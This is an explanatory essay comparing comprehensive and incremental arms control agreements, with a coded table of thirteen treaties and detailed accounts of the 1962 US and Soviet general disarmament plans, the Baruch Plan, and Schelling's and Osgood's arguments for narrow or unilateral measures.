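# Comprehensive and Incremental Arms Control Agreements: When Bundled Frameworks Succeed

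## What counts as a comprehensive or an incremental agreement

Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding, deploying or using weapons, whether or not any weapons are eliminated. Disarmament means reducing weapons or forces, possibly to zero. States that want either can write many limits into one comprehensive agreement, whose parts everyone accepts together, or they can conclude a series of narrow, incremental agreements, each valid without the next. Anyone who wants international limits on artificial intelligence faces the same choice.

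Broad and narrow arms control efforts have each had successes and failures. *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen, 2002) recounts that a decade of American proposals after 1945 produced nothing tangible. In the mid-1950s policymakers began to turn from general and complete disarmament (the plan to abolish national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order) towards "limited partial measures". Narrow treaties followed, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Some broad packages were also agreed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, covers the spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament and civilian nuclear technology, and almost every state belongs to it. Some narrow projects, meanwhile, stalled. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for talks to stop the production of fissile material, the explosive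 ingredient of nuclear weapons. According to *Conference on Disarmament*, a guide by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, it then could not set up the committee to hold them.

### Four features of breadth

People who call an agreement "comprehensive" may mean that it covers many issues, that its limits go deep, that many states must join, or that its parts depend on one another. An agreement can have any of these features without the others. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), similarly warn against rating institutions on a single scale from weaker to stronger, because the scale combines several distinct features.

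Scope, or the number of issues an agreement covers, is harder to measure than it sounds because nobody has a fixed unit for an issue. Koremenos and colleagues ask whether trade in all commodities is one issue or whether farm goods and manufactures are two, and one could ask the same about missiles, submarines and bombers. They find it more practical to track changes in scope, which grows when negotiators add matters that governments could clearly have handled separately. Their example is the Helsinki talks of the 1970s, which grouped security, economic and humanitarian questions into "baskets".

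Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement of 1972 (SALT I) was shallow. It froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was deep but narrow. It applied to two countries and abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Total bans on one activity are typically deep and narrow, although the depth differs from state to state. A landmine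 ban, for example, changes little for a government that never meant to lay any.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces many diplomats' and scholars' belief that wide membership weakens limits to an unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven states choose a single rule by majority vote, the state with the sixth-strictest preference gets its way. If only the five states that want the strictest rules join, the third-strictest preference wins, and the rule is tighter. Gilligan shows that when each member can have its own limit, the trade-off disappears for a large class of problems, and leaving states out only loses their contribution.

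Arms treaties have often used that freedom. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio among five navies, and Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that the United States and Britain held Japan to six ships' worth of strength for every ten of theirs. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, describe this open inequality as a standing source of dispute between the "haves" and the "have nots".

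How much the parts of an agreement depend on each other is the feature most easily missed, since two treaties of equal length can differ completely in this respect. Sometimes the subject matter makes the parts interdependent. In the law of the sea negotiations, according to Koremenos and colleagues, governments could not settle who controls coastal waters without also settling questions about fishing rights and the coastal environment. Other ocean questions had little in common, and diplomats combined them mainly because of how they framed the whole subject. Issue linkage means that governments make agreement on one issue conditional on agreement on another.

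### Bundles, stages, series and frameworks

To see how tightly an agreement ties its parts together, ask what happens to the rest when one part fails.

In a bundle, or package, the parties accept or reject the set as a whole, so if one part fails, the rest fails too. The Convention on the Law of the Sea is the standard example from outside arms control. Its drafters worked on the principle that ocean problems, in the words of the United Nations, "need to be considered as a whole", and its preamble states the aim of settling "all issues relating to the law of the sea". The convention was adopted in 1982, entered into force in 1994 and has 172 parties (United Nations, 1982).

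A staged plan is also a single agreement, but the parties carry it out in a fixed order, and each stage begins only when they judge the previous one complete. If the plan fails halfway, the early cuts stay in place and the later ones are not made. The order of the stages and the choice of who certifies each one complete are therefore as contentious as the cuts themselves.

If one treaty in a series of separate treaties fails, only that treaty is lost. Joining one treaty does not legally bind a government to join the next.

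A framework treaty contains general duties and a procedure for adding specific rules later. Those rules go into protocols, which are separate instruments that states accept one by one, and the framework survives if a protocol fails. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, works this way. Its members added a protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1995.

Real agreements do not always fit neatly into one category. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The two formed a political package but were legally separate texts, and the ABM Treaty stayed in force decades longer than SALT I, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

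### What an agreement has to get through

Any agreement, comprehensive or incremental, needs the consent of the states that matter, ratification at home, a way to check compliance, and enough continuing value to keep its members from leaving.

Consent depends on the zone of agreement, the set of deals that every party whose consent is needed prefers to no deal. If the zone is empty, negotiating skill cannot produce an agreement. If the text stays the same, adding a state with a veto can shrink the zone but cannot enlarge it. The extreme case is a consensus rule, under which any one participant can block a decision. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, traces the present rule to 1978, when the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament required the negotiating committee that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus. The Disarmament Commission,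 a separate body, only had to "make every effort" to reach consensus.

The rules of the Conference on Disarmament still require it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus", so any member can veto procedure as well as decisions. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, a member who objects need not give reasons. This is how one narrow measure, the halt to fissile material production, could stall at the stage of forming a committee.

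Governments can also choose whose consent they need. The states behind the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went ahead without several major military powers, which still refuse to sign. This made agreement easier but left some of the most important armies outside the treaty.

Ratification involves legislatures, and Daase and Kuhn list avoiding a domestic fight among the reasons governments prefer informal deals. Ratification can also give states a second chance to block a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

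Verification is how parties check that others comply, using methods that range from satellites to on-site inspectors. Larsen blames the failure of the early post-war proposals mainly on Soviet objections to checks that the West considered essential. Daase and Kuhn call it paradoxical that states tend to accept intrusive inspection once they trust each other somewhat, and refuse it where mistrust makes it most necessary. For biological weapons, states gave up on verification altogether because nobody could inspect every laboratory capable of making them.

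An agreement's survival is the hardest outcome to plan for. No world authority compels states to join or obey a treaty, so, as Gilligan points out, it has to be worth joining and keeping. Five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed their view of anti-personnel mines.

Depth also makes an agreement harder to sustain. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff and respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for a number of rounds. The threat of a two-round suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about trade, but the logic applies to any agreement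 in which each side would gain by cheating alone, as is often the case with limits on weapons.

### Thirteen cases, coded

The table applies these distinctions to agreements and failed plans from 1922 to 2026. The depth ratings for SALT I, the INF Treaty and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) follow Downs and colleagues; the others are rougher judgements based on the written terms. The Law of the Sea Convention is there for comparison.

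| Agreement or plan | Issues covered | Depth | Whose consent | Parts tied together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Warships and Pacific bases | High | Five naval powers | Yes | In force; many violations |
| General and complete disarmament, 1959–64 | All forces and weapons | Total | All major powers | Yes, in stages | No treaty |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Partial | Three nuclear powers, then any state | One main rule | In force |
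| NPT, 1968 | Spread, disarmament, civilian technology | High for "have nots", low for "haves" | Open to all | Yes | In force since 1970 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Strategic missile launchers | Low | Two superpowers | Paired with ABM Treaty | Expired 1977 |
| Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, 1973–89 | Forces in central Europe | Never settled | Two alliances | Never settled | No treaty |
| CCW, 1980 | Several conventional weapons | Mixed | Any willing state | No, separate protocols | In force since 1983 |
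| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Nearly all uses of the sea | Mixed | Open to all | Yes | In force since 1994 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | One class of missile | Total | Two superpowers | One main rule | Missiles destroyed; ended 2019 |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Five types of heavy weapon | High | Two alliances | Yes | In force 1992; now defunct |
| CTBT, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Total | 44 named states | One main rule | Signed; not in force |
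| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | One weapon | Total | Any willing state | One main rule | In force since 1999; five exits in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Strategic nuclear arms | Medium | United States and Russia | Yes | Term ran to February 2026 |

### What counts as success

An agreement can be judged successful if states sign it, if it enters into force, if states comply with it, or if it has an effect that would not have happened otherwise. Whether broad or narrow agreements rank higher depends on which of these measures is used.

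Eleven of the thirteen cases produced a signed text, and ten of those took legal effect. Five remain in force: the 1963 test ban, the NPT, the CCW, the Law of the Sea Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty. Two of the five are narrow and three are broad, so breadth does not distinguish them from the other cases. All five are open to any state, whereas the deals confined to two rivals or two blocs have all lapsed or collapsed. The thirteen cases were chosen for contrast, so they can't prove a general rule.

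Compliance is a misleading measure of a treaty's success. Downs and colleagues compare it to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can keep its count low by playing easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign what they already expect to honour. SALT I has a good compliance record because it required little. Under the Washington treaty, two American aircraft carriers came out near 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced. Yet Downs and colleagues report wide agreement among scholars that this was the most ambitious arms control treaty ever written. Counting only violations therefore leads to recommending shallow treaties, and since many narrow treaties were also shallow, it makes the incremental approach look more successful than it was.

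Most people care about a treaty's effect, but judging it requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and Daase and Kuhn credit the NPT. They may well be right, but the gap between forecast and outcome is weak evidence because the forecast may have been too pessimistic. The deep cuts under the INF and CFE treaties at the end of the Cold War look impressive compared with Soviet plans of the early 1980s, but Downs and colleagues object that the political system behind those plans soon ceased to exist, so some of the cuts might have happened without any treaty.

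People also want different things from arms control. Maurer says some seek disarmament, some seek a stable balance in which nobody gains by striking first, and some seek an advantage for the states they trust. Supporters of disarmament often welcome a partial treaty as a first step, and many praised the INF Treaty as one. Advocates of stability tend to see a partial measure as a missed chance to control the whole military problem. The two groups can therefore agree on the facts about a narrow treaty and still disagree about whether it worked.

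## The case for settling everything in one agreement

A government that regards partial treaties as a distraction can propose to negotiate about all weapons at once. The Soviet Union and the United States both proposed such plans in 1962, and their papers contain the fullest statement of the argument for negotiating this way. The argument rests on three claims: limits on one weapon shift effort to others, a cut that looks fair by itself can upset the overall military balance, and states will give up their arms only if they can see how the process ends.

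### The argument and its weak points

Substitution means moving effort from a restricted weapon or activity to an unrestricted one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship. The navies then competed by building cruisers. Supporters of a comprehensive agreement conclude that a limit works only if it covers everything a state might build instead.

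Substitution is rarely complete, though. A navy that wanted battleships and has to settle for cruisers has lost something. Governments can also close a gap once they notice it, as Britain, the United States and Japan did when they agreed cruiser limits in London in 1930. Even a treaty covering every known weapon would leave out those not yet invented. The American plan of 1962 would have required governments to report any discovery of possible military significance to an international body, which could set up expert groups to recommend controls, but the duty to report had no obvious limit.

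The argument from balance rests on the fact that states use one kind of weapon to make up for weakness in another. In 1961 the West relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet ground forces, so a treaty that cut only missiles and bombers could have left it worse off even if both sides cut equally. This reasoning probably lay behind a dispute that John McCloy (1961), Kennedy's disarmament adviser, described in *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11* as the only one still open inside the US government. The Defense Department wanted cuts in delivery vehicles (the missiles, aircraft and ships that carry nuclear weapons) to go ahead only alongside cuts in troops and conventional arms.

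The Soviet government set out its own version of this argument in a memorandum of March 1962, which Zorin and Dean (1962) forwarded from the Geneva disarmament talks to the United Nations in *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*. The Soviet government argued that partial measures raise hard questions about control and the balance of forces while states still hold powerful missiles and nuclear weapons.

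A bundle solves this problem only if the parties agree on what counts as balanced. They have to decide how many tanks offset a bomber, or how many missiles a base in Turkey is worth, and every added category raises another such question. In 1961 both governments accepted that no state should gain a military advantage at any stage, but each then wrote a first stage that suited its own forces. A small cut in one weapon may be easier to accept, since it leaves each side with plenty of other arms.

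The claim about the end point is that a government asked to give up half its army will want to know whether its rivals will go on to give up the rest of theirs, and who will protect it then. The Soviet memorandum warned that even after two stages of deep cuts, only complete disarmament could guarantee against a new arms race. To provide that protection, the United States proposed a United Nations force that would grow as national armies shrank, until no state could challenge it.

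But a visible end point can also put governments off, because they have to agree on details such as who will command a world army. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told McCloy that the capitalist, socialist and neutral countries should command it jointly, according to the Soviet record in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). The Soviet draft treaty gave the three groups equal representation in the command and required them to decide by agreement, so any group could have stopped the force from acting. Governments were therefore arguing about the last year of the plan before they had begun to disarm. They have also signed treaties with no agreed end point, such as SALT I, which suggests that they need one less than the argument assumes.

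### The Baruch Plan

The order of steps had already been an issue in an earlier, narrower plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

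Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto, its main protection in a Security Council where it was usually outvoted.

Each proposal put the risk during the transition on the other side. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs without any way of knowing whether others were building them. The commission backed the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and went no further.

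### From Khrushchev's speech to the agreed principles

Speaking for the Soviet Union at the UN General Assembly in September 1959, Khrushchev widened the subject from atomic energy to all armed force. He said that the arms race "only complicates and confuses the solution of any issue in dispute" and proposed that all states disarm completely within four years. Time's *The United Nations The Old Songs* reported that armies, navies and air forces would cease to exist. In the first stage, according to a United Nations summary record, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would be limited to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each.

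Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had presented his own disarmament proposal at the Assembly's previous meeting, so the idea was not exclusively Soviet, though people remembered Khrushchev's proposal. In November 1959 the Assembly endorsed general and complete disarmament as a goal, but in June 1960 the Soviet side broke off the talks that followed.

In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, McCloy and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet negotiator, met in Washington, Moscow and New York to try to agree on a basis for new talks. In his opening draft, quoted in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, McCloy proposed seeking the "widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading towards universal disarmament. That wording left room for partial deals, but the Soviet side wanted a commitment to the whole programme.

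*Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), submitted to the General Assembly on 20 September, set out the resulting eight principles, which diplomats know as the McCloy-Zorin principles. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and would supply men for a UN peace force. They would disarm in stages, each with a time limit, and would begin a new stage only after deciding that they had carried out and verified the last one. Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization could go anywhere necessary to check compliance, and no state could veto a visit.

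The final principle was a compromise on how much to bundle. Governments could agree on individual measures early and carry them out, provided that these did not hold up the total programme and would "facilitate and form part of" it. An American could read this as permission for a separate test ban, while a Soviet diplomat could read it as a promise that no separate measure would replace the whole programme.

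The two governments agreed only after the Americans dropped a sentence about inspection. Under that sentence, inspectors would have confirmed that the forces and arms a state kept did not exceed the agreed levels, as well as watching it destroy the rest. Zorin accepted everything else in the American text. McCloy and Dean's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* recommended to Washington that it give way and restate the American position in a separate letter. The two governments thus agreed on principles by setting aside the issue on which the later negotiations would fail. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported the next day that they also could not agree on how to restart the wider talks or whom to include, though diplomats in New York still called the statement a breakthrough.

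### Two drafts for the same goal

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962, and the Soviet delegation presented a complete draft treaty the next day. The United States replied on 18 April with an outline of treaty provisions, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) prints in full. Both plans had three stages and the same goal of a disarmed world, but they differed on how to reach it.

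| | Soviet draft treaty, March 1962 | US Outline, April 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Six months' preparation, two stages of 15 months, one of 12 | Two stages of three years, a third of agreed length |
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | All destroyed in Stage I | 30 percent cut in Stage I, half the remainder in Stage II, the rest in Stage III |
| Foreign bases | All closed in Stage I | Agreed bases closed in Stage II, the rest in Stage III |
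| US and Soviet forces, each | 1.7 million, then 1 million, then police only | 2.1 million, then 1.05 million, then internal security forces only |
| Nuclear weapons themselves | Destroyed in Stage II | Reduced in Stage II, eliminated in Stage III |
| Making fissile material for weapons | Ends in Stage II | Ends in Stage I |
| Checks on arms that states keep | None before Stage III | From Stage I, zone by zone |
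| Needed to enter into force | The Security Council's five permanent members, their allies and some non-aligned states | The United States, the Soviet Union and other agreed states |

The troop figures are not quite comparable, and they are closer than they look, because the Soviet ceilings included civilian employees of the armed forces while the American ones counted only full-time uniformed personnel.

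### The US Outline, stage by stage

In Stage I the parties would cut their main armaments by 30 percent. The Outline sorted these into ten categories, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles down to artillery and warships of 400 tons or more. Each government would declare its stock, then remove a tenth of it in each of three years. It would first put the weapons into internationally supervised depots and later destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. A country with 1,000 tanks would have 700 at the end of Stage I and, after a further cut of half, 350 at the end of Stage II. Countries that began reducing only in Stage II would cut by 65 percent, which would also take them from 1,000 tanks to 350.

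Cutting everything by the same percentage avoided the problem of comparing tanks with bombers. It also preserved existing inequalities. The United States had more long-range bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union in 1962 and would still have had more after Stage I.

Stage I of the comprehensive American plan allowed some substitution, since governments could keep producing limited numbers of weapons if they destroyed additional ones to compensate. In the April version, a government could do this within a whole category. It could build new Minuteman missiles, for instance, and scrap extra B-52 bombers, as long as the category's total destructive capability also fell by a tenth each year. American negotiators tightened the rule in August. The amended text, which Stevenson sent to the United Nations (*Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, 1962), required governments to scrap weapons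 of the same type as the ones they built and prohibited the testing and production of new types.

American and Soviet forces would fall to 2.1 million each, and other major powers would accept agreed levels no higher than that. Most remaining states would come down to 100,000 troops or one percent of their population, whichever was higher.

Stage I also contained many nuclear measures. The parties would stop making fissile material for weapons and end nuclear tests, unless a separate treaty had already banned the tests. States with nuclear weapons would not hand control of them to others, and states without them would not seek any. The two superpowers would each transfer an agreed quantity of weapons-grade uranium to other uses. No state would place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. To lower the risk of accidental war, governments would announce major troop movements, accept observation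 posts at ports and railway centres, and set up fast communications between their leaders.

The International Disarmament Organization would begin work when the treaty entered into force. All parties would sit in its General Conference. A smaller Control Council, with the major powers as permanent members, would direct an administrator and the inspectors.

The Outline suggested a system of zones for checking what states kept. Each country would divide its territory into an agreed number of zones and declare how many weapons and troops each contained, without revealing where they were. Other countries would then choose a zone for inspection. The country being inspected would disclose the exact locations in that zone, and inspectors would search it from the air and on the ground while watching for anything moving in or out. Once opened, a zone would stay open, and by the end of Stage III the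 inspectors would have covered the whole country. Because a government would not know which zone came next, it would have to be honest about all of them.

In Stage II the parties would halve what remained and extend the cuts to lighter arms and to chemical and biological weapons. They would begin to reduce nuclear stockpiles and, in the last six months of the stage, register every remaining nuclear weapon. They would also set up the UN Peace Force and accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in legal disputes. In Stage III they would eliminate the rest, apart from agreed forces for internal order.

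Stage II could begin only once the parties had carried out every Stage I obligation and finished all preparations for Stage II, and all "militarily significant" states had joined. For Stage III, every state with armed forces had to join. The Control Council would review the conditions in the last three months of each stage. If a permanent member objected, it could have the stage extended by up to three months. If it still objected, under the April text, the matter went to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could use its veto. The August amendment replaced this with a two-thirds vote of the Control Council that had to include both the United States and the Soviet Union.

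American diplomats who had opposed a veto over punishment in 1946 now wanted a veto over each new round of disarmament, because no president could let other countries vote the United States into one. The Soviet draft, by contrast, let the Control Council decide by a two-thirds majority, with no veto. According to the Soviet memorandum, the new organisation would only establish facts, and any enforcement would remain with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto.

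The requirement that all militarily significant states join was just as serious an obstacle. Zorin and Dean listed only seventeen participants in the Eighteen-Nation Committee because France, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, stayed away. Communist China had no seat in Geneva or at the United Nations. Stage II could hardly have begun without these two countries, so the plan gave a veto to governments that had no part in writing it. The same difficulty arose earlier under the Soviet draft, which required France to ratify before anyone disarmed.

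### Where the talks stuck

The negotiators could not agree on which weapons to destroy first. The Soviet Union wanted to start with the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear bombs. Khrushchev had explained to McCloy in 1961 that the bombs are easy to hide but of little use without carriers. The Soviet draft tied destroying the carriers to closing all foreign bases and withdrawing troops, and the memorandum called these measures "indissolubly interconnected".

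The logic about hidden bombs was reasonable, but the military result was lopsided. Within 15 months the United States would have lost its nuclear delivery forces and left Europe, while a Soviet army of up to 1.7 million remained on the same continent as America's allies. The American plan had the opposite bias, because it left both sides with most of their missiles and the United States with its overseas bases throughout Stage I. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, narrowed the gap but did not close it when he offered in September 1962 to let the two powers keep a small number of missiles until the end of Stage II, and a year later until the end of Stage III.

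The two governments disagreed more deeply about inspection. Suppose a government declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors. If it really had 1,500, it now has 1,200 left, not the 700 it claims, and the inspectors at the destruction site cannot tell. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to check the arms each side kept as well. The Soviet government replied in its memorandum that neither side knew the other's true numbers anyway, and that both would be safer once each had made real cuts. The quantity of unchecked arms would shrink from stage to stage, and after complete disarmament inspectors could go anywhere.

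This reply is weak because hidden arms need not shrink along with declared ones. Five hundred hidden missiles are a large advantage against an honest rival with 1,000. After two American-style stages, the rival has 350, fewer than the hidden missiles alone. The Soviet method gave the least assurance when cheating would bring the greatest advantage.

Soviet officials also feared what inspection might reveal. Khrushchev told McCloy that inspection ahead of disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence", and that a side which saw the other's real strength might lose interest in disarming. He may have been thinking of his own missiles, which were far fewer than Soviet boasts implied. The zone system would have reduced this danger by keeping locations secret until a zone came up for inspection, but a country with few missiles might still have revealed a large share of them in a single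 zone. The two sides wanted inspection to protect them from different things, though this case doesn't show whether broad agreements are always harder to inspect.

Because the measures came as a package, these disputes also held up points on which the drafts largely agreed. Both plans would have banned nuclear tests in Stage I, stopped nuclear states from passing their weapons to others, and kept weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. Governments later took up all three measures in narrower treaties. McCloy had seen the risk in August 1961, when he told Kennedy of a concern that the Soviet side would use any mention of a test ban to merge the test talks with the general disarmament talks. He still wanted the American plan to mention the ban, in wording that showed the United States hoped for a test ban treaty without waiting for general disarmament. In Geneva, the three nuclear powers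 taking part discussed testing in their own subcommittee.

### How seriously the governments meant it

Many people have dismissed the exercise as propaganda, and American documents provide good evidence for that view. State Department instructions for the September 1961 talks said that a willingness to negotiate would help "maintain our posture of reasonableness". McCloy and Dean argued that accepting the principles would end the Soviet "monopoly on general and complete disarmament" and give the idea "a distinctly American twist". They also wanted to tell the press that disarmament was not "just around the corner". Secretary of State Dean Rusk said on the telephone that the statement was neither a disarmament agreement nor a plan. McCloy's August memorandum said that Stevenson would soon advise on the American plan's "marketability" at the United Nations.

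Comparable Soviet papers on motive are scarcer, but the draft treaty also suggests that the Soviet government did not expect American agreement. It demanded the end of every American base abroad within 15 months.

Other evidence suggests that some officials wanted an agreement. Khrushchev was more flexible in private than in his published draft. He told McCloy that the two sides could begin with ground weapons and keep their missiles for a time, if the Americans preferred. He was also willing to put inspectors at rail junctions, highways, ports and airfields, a list similar to that of the observation posts in the American Outline nine months later. This is some evidence that he was serious, because an offer made only for show would have been most generous in public. But it is weak evidence, because he was speaking to an opponent's envoy and had spent the first part of the same conversation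 threatening nuclear war over Berlin.

On the American side, McCloy told Khrushchev that he had to hurry home to help get a bill for a permanent disarmament agency through Congress, and the agency existed by the following year. Defense Department officials disputed the order of the cuts, possibly because they thought the plan might one day bind them, although they could also have been guarding against a public commitment. In Geneva, delegates held 46 plenary sessions in the first eleven weeks and provisionally accepted a draft preamble that still contained alternative wordings.

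Most likely, both governments wanted credit for proposing disarmament, and a few people in each would have been glad to see it happen. But they could have deadlocked even if both had been sincere. The Americans would still have feared hidden missiles, and the Soviets would still have feared revealing their real strength to a stronger rival. Neither could accept the other's first stage without risking what it feared, however attractive it found the third stage.

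## The case for narrow agreements taken one at a time

Before delegates gathered in Geneva in 1962, some American strategists had already concluded that general disarmament was the wrong thing to negotiate. The best known were the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They thought arms control should make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. None of this required eliminating weapons, and people would still know how to build them afterward. Schelling and Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), "Man's capability for self-destruction cannot be eradicated–he knows too much!"

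In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that countries might be nervous in a nearly disarmed world, because cheating matters more when arms are few. He thought Americans reacted so complacently to Sputnik, the first satellite, because they already had enough weapons that no single Soviet advance could upset the balance.

### Judging each measure by itself

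These strategists worried most about the advantage of striking first. Suppose two countries both prefer peace, but each keeps its bombers on open airfields where a surprise attack would destroy them. In a crisis, each has a reason to attack first, and each knows the other has the same reason. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes the effort to remove it as the central contribution of the arms control writers of 1960.

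Both countries would be safer with forces that could survive an attack, since neither would have to launch quickly. That can mean keeping some weapons, or even adding them. Missile submarines are hard to find, so their owner can wait before firing. The US Outline of 1962 would have cut submarine missiles by the same 30 percent as bombers, even though the submarine missiles were more likely to survive an attack.

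Schelling also objected to the usual defence of small agreements as "steps toward" general disarmament. If that is their purpose, the value of a treaty signed today depends on later treaties that may never come. He preferred to judge limited measures "on their individual merits", by asking whether each one made a surprise attack less tempting or a false alarm less dangerous.

An exchange of information can pass this test even if neither side cuts its weapons. In Schelling's example, each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level. If they have to guess, each will guess high and build more, which gives the other a reason to do the same. The two sides don't need to trust each other to make the exchange. Schelling noted that ancient rulers who hated each other had exchanged hostages to keep the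 peace, and he thought two governments would understand their common interest better if they admitted their distrust.

Schelling acknowledged that a reconnaissance satellite might warn a country of an attack or help an attacker find targets, and that experts could disagree about which use mattered more. New technology might reverse the answer before diplomats had settled on a rule. He also conceded that small measures can be lopsided, while a larger package tends to be fairer because measures that favour one side offset measures that favour the other. He noticed that Americans argued more about a ban on small nuclear tests than about a ban on all tests. Splitting a package to judge each measure separately may therefore leave measures that nobody will accept on their own.

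Jervis also objects that some states are aggressive whether or not they feel safe. The theory treats the two sides as interchangeable, each frightened of the other. That may fit 1914, but Britain tried conciliation in the 1930s and war still came. He notes that arms control made unprecedented progress while the Soviet Union was liberalising under Mikhail Gorbachev, and he credits domestic change there more than new technology or clever ideas. Jervis accepts that even an aggressive state can blunder into a war it does not want, so there is still a case for safeguards against accidents and false alarms. There is less reason to expect such safeguards to grow into deep cuts while the two governments remain hostile.

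### Restraint without a treaty

If a measure serves both sides on its own merits, they may not need to sign anything. Schelling's main example was nuclear testing, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped in late 1958 without a treaty or inspection rights. Each apparently expected the others to resume if it did. Schelling saw similar habits elsewhere: American and Soviet bombers kept to patrol lines the other side could recognise, and neither country jammed the other's military communications.

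Informal limits have to be simple because nobody writes down the exceptions. Two governments can each stop testing and see that the other has stopped, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same limit on the size or altitude of tests. Informal restraint therefore works best for complete bans on one easily recognised activity.

Schelling suggested in 1960 that the pause in nuclear testing might last. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. A treaty might not have prevented this, but the Soviet government would have had to give notice of withdrawal or openly break its promise.

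Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had a more active plan. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he argued that the habits behind the arms race could also slow it. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," he said, so a peaceful move might induce a peaceful one. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) and set it out in his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

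Under GRIT, a government announces a small concession, carries it out without waiting for a deal, and invites the other side to respond however it chooses. If the other side responds, the next concession can be riskier. If it doesn't, the government has lost little and can try a different small concession. The two sides don't have to agree in advance on how many tanks offset a bomber, but each has to accept that the other can reverse its concession at any time.

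Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear diplomacy, argues that two American presidents used the method. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed eight weeks later. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced his own in October. A treaty on those weapons would probably have taken years. In a less famous case, Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev announced on the same day in April 1964 that each would reduce planned production of fissile material.

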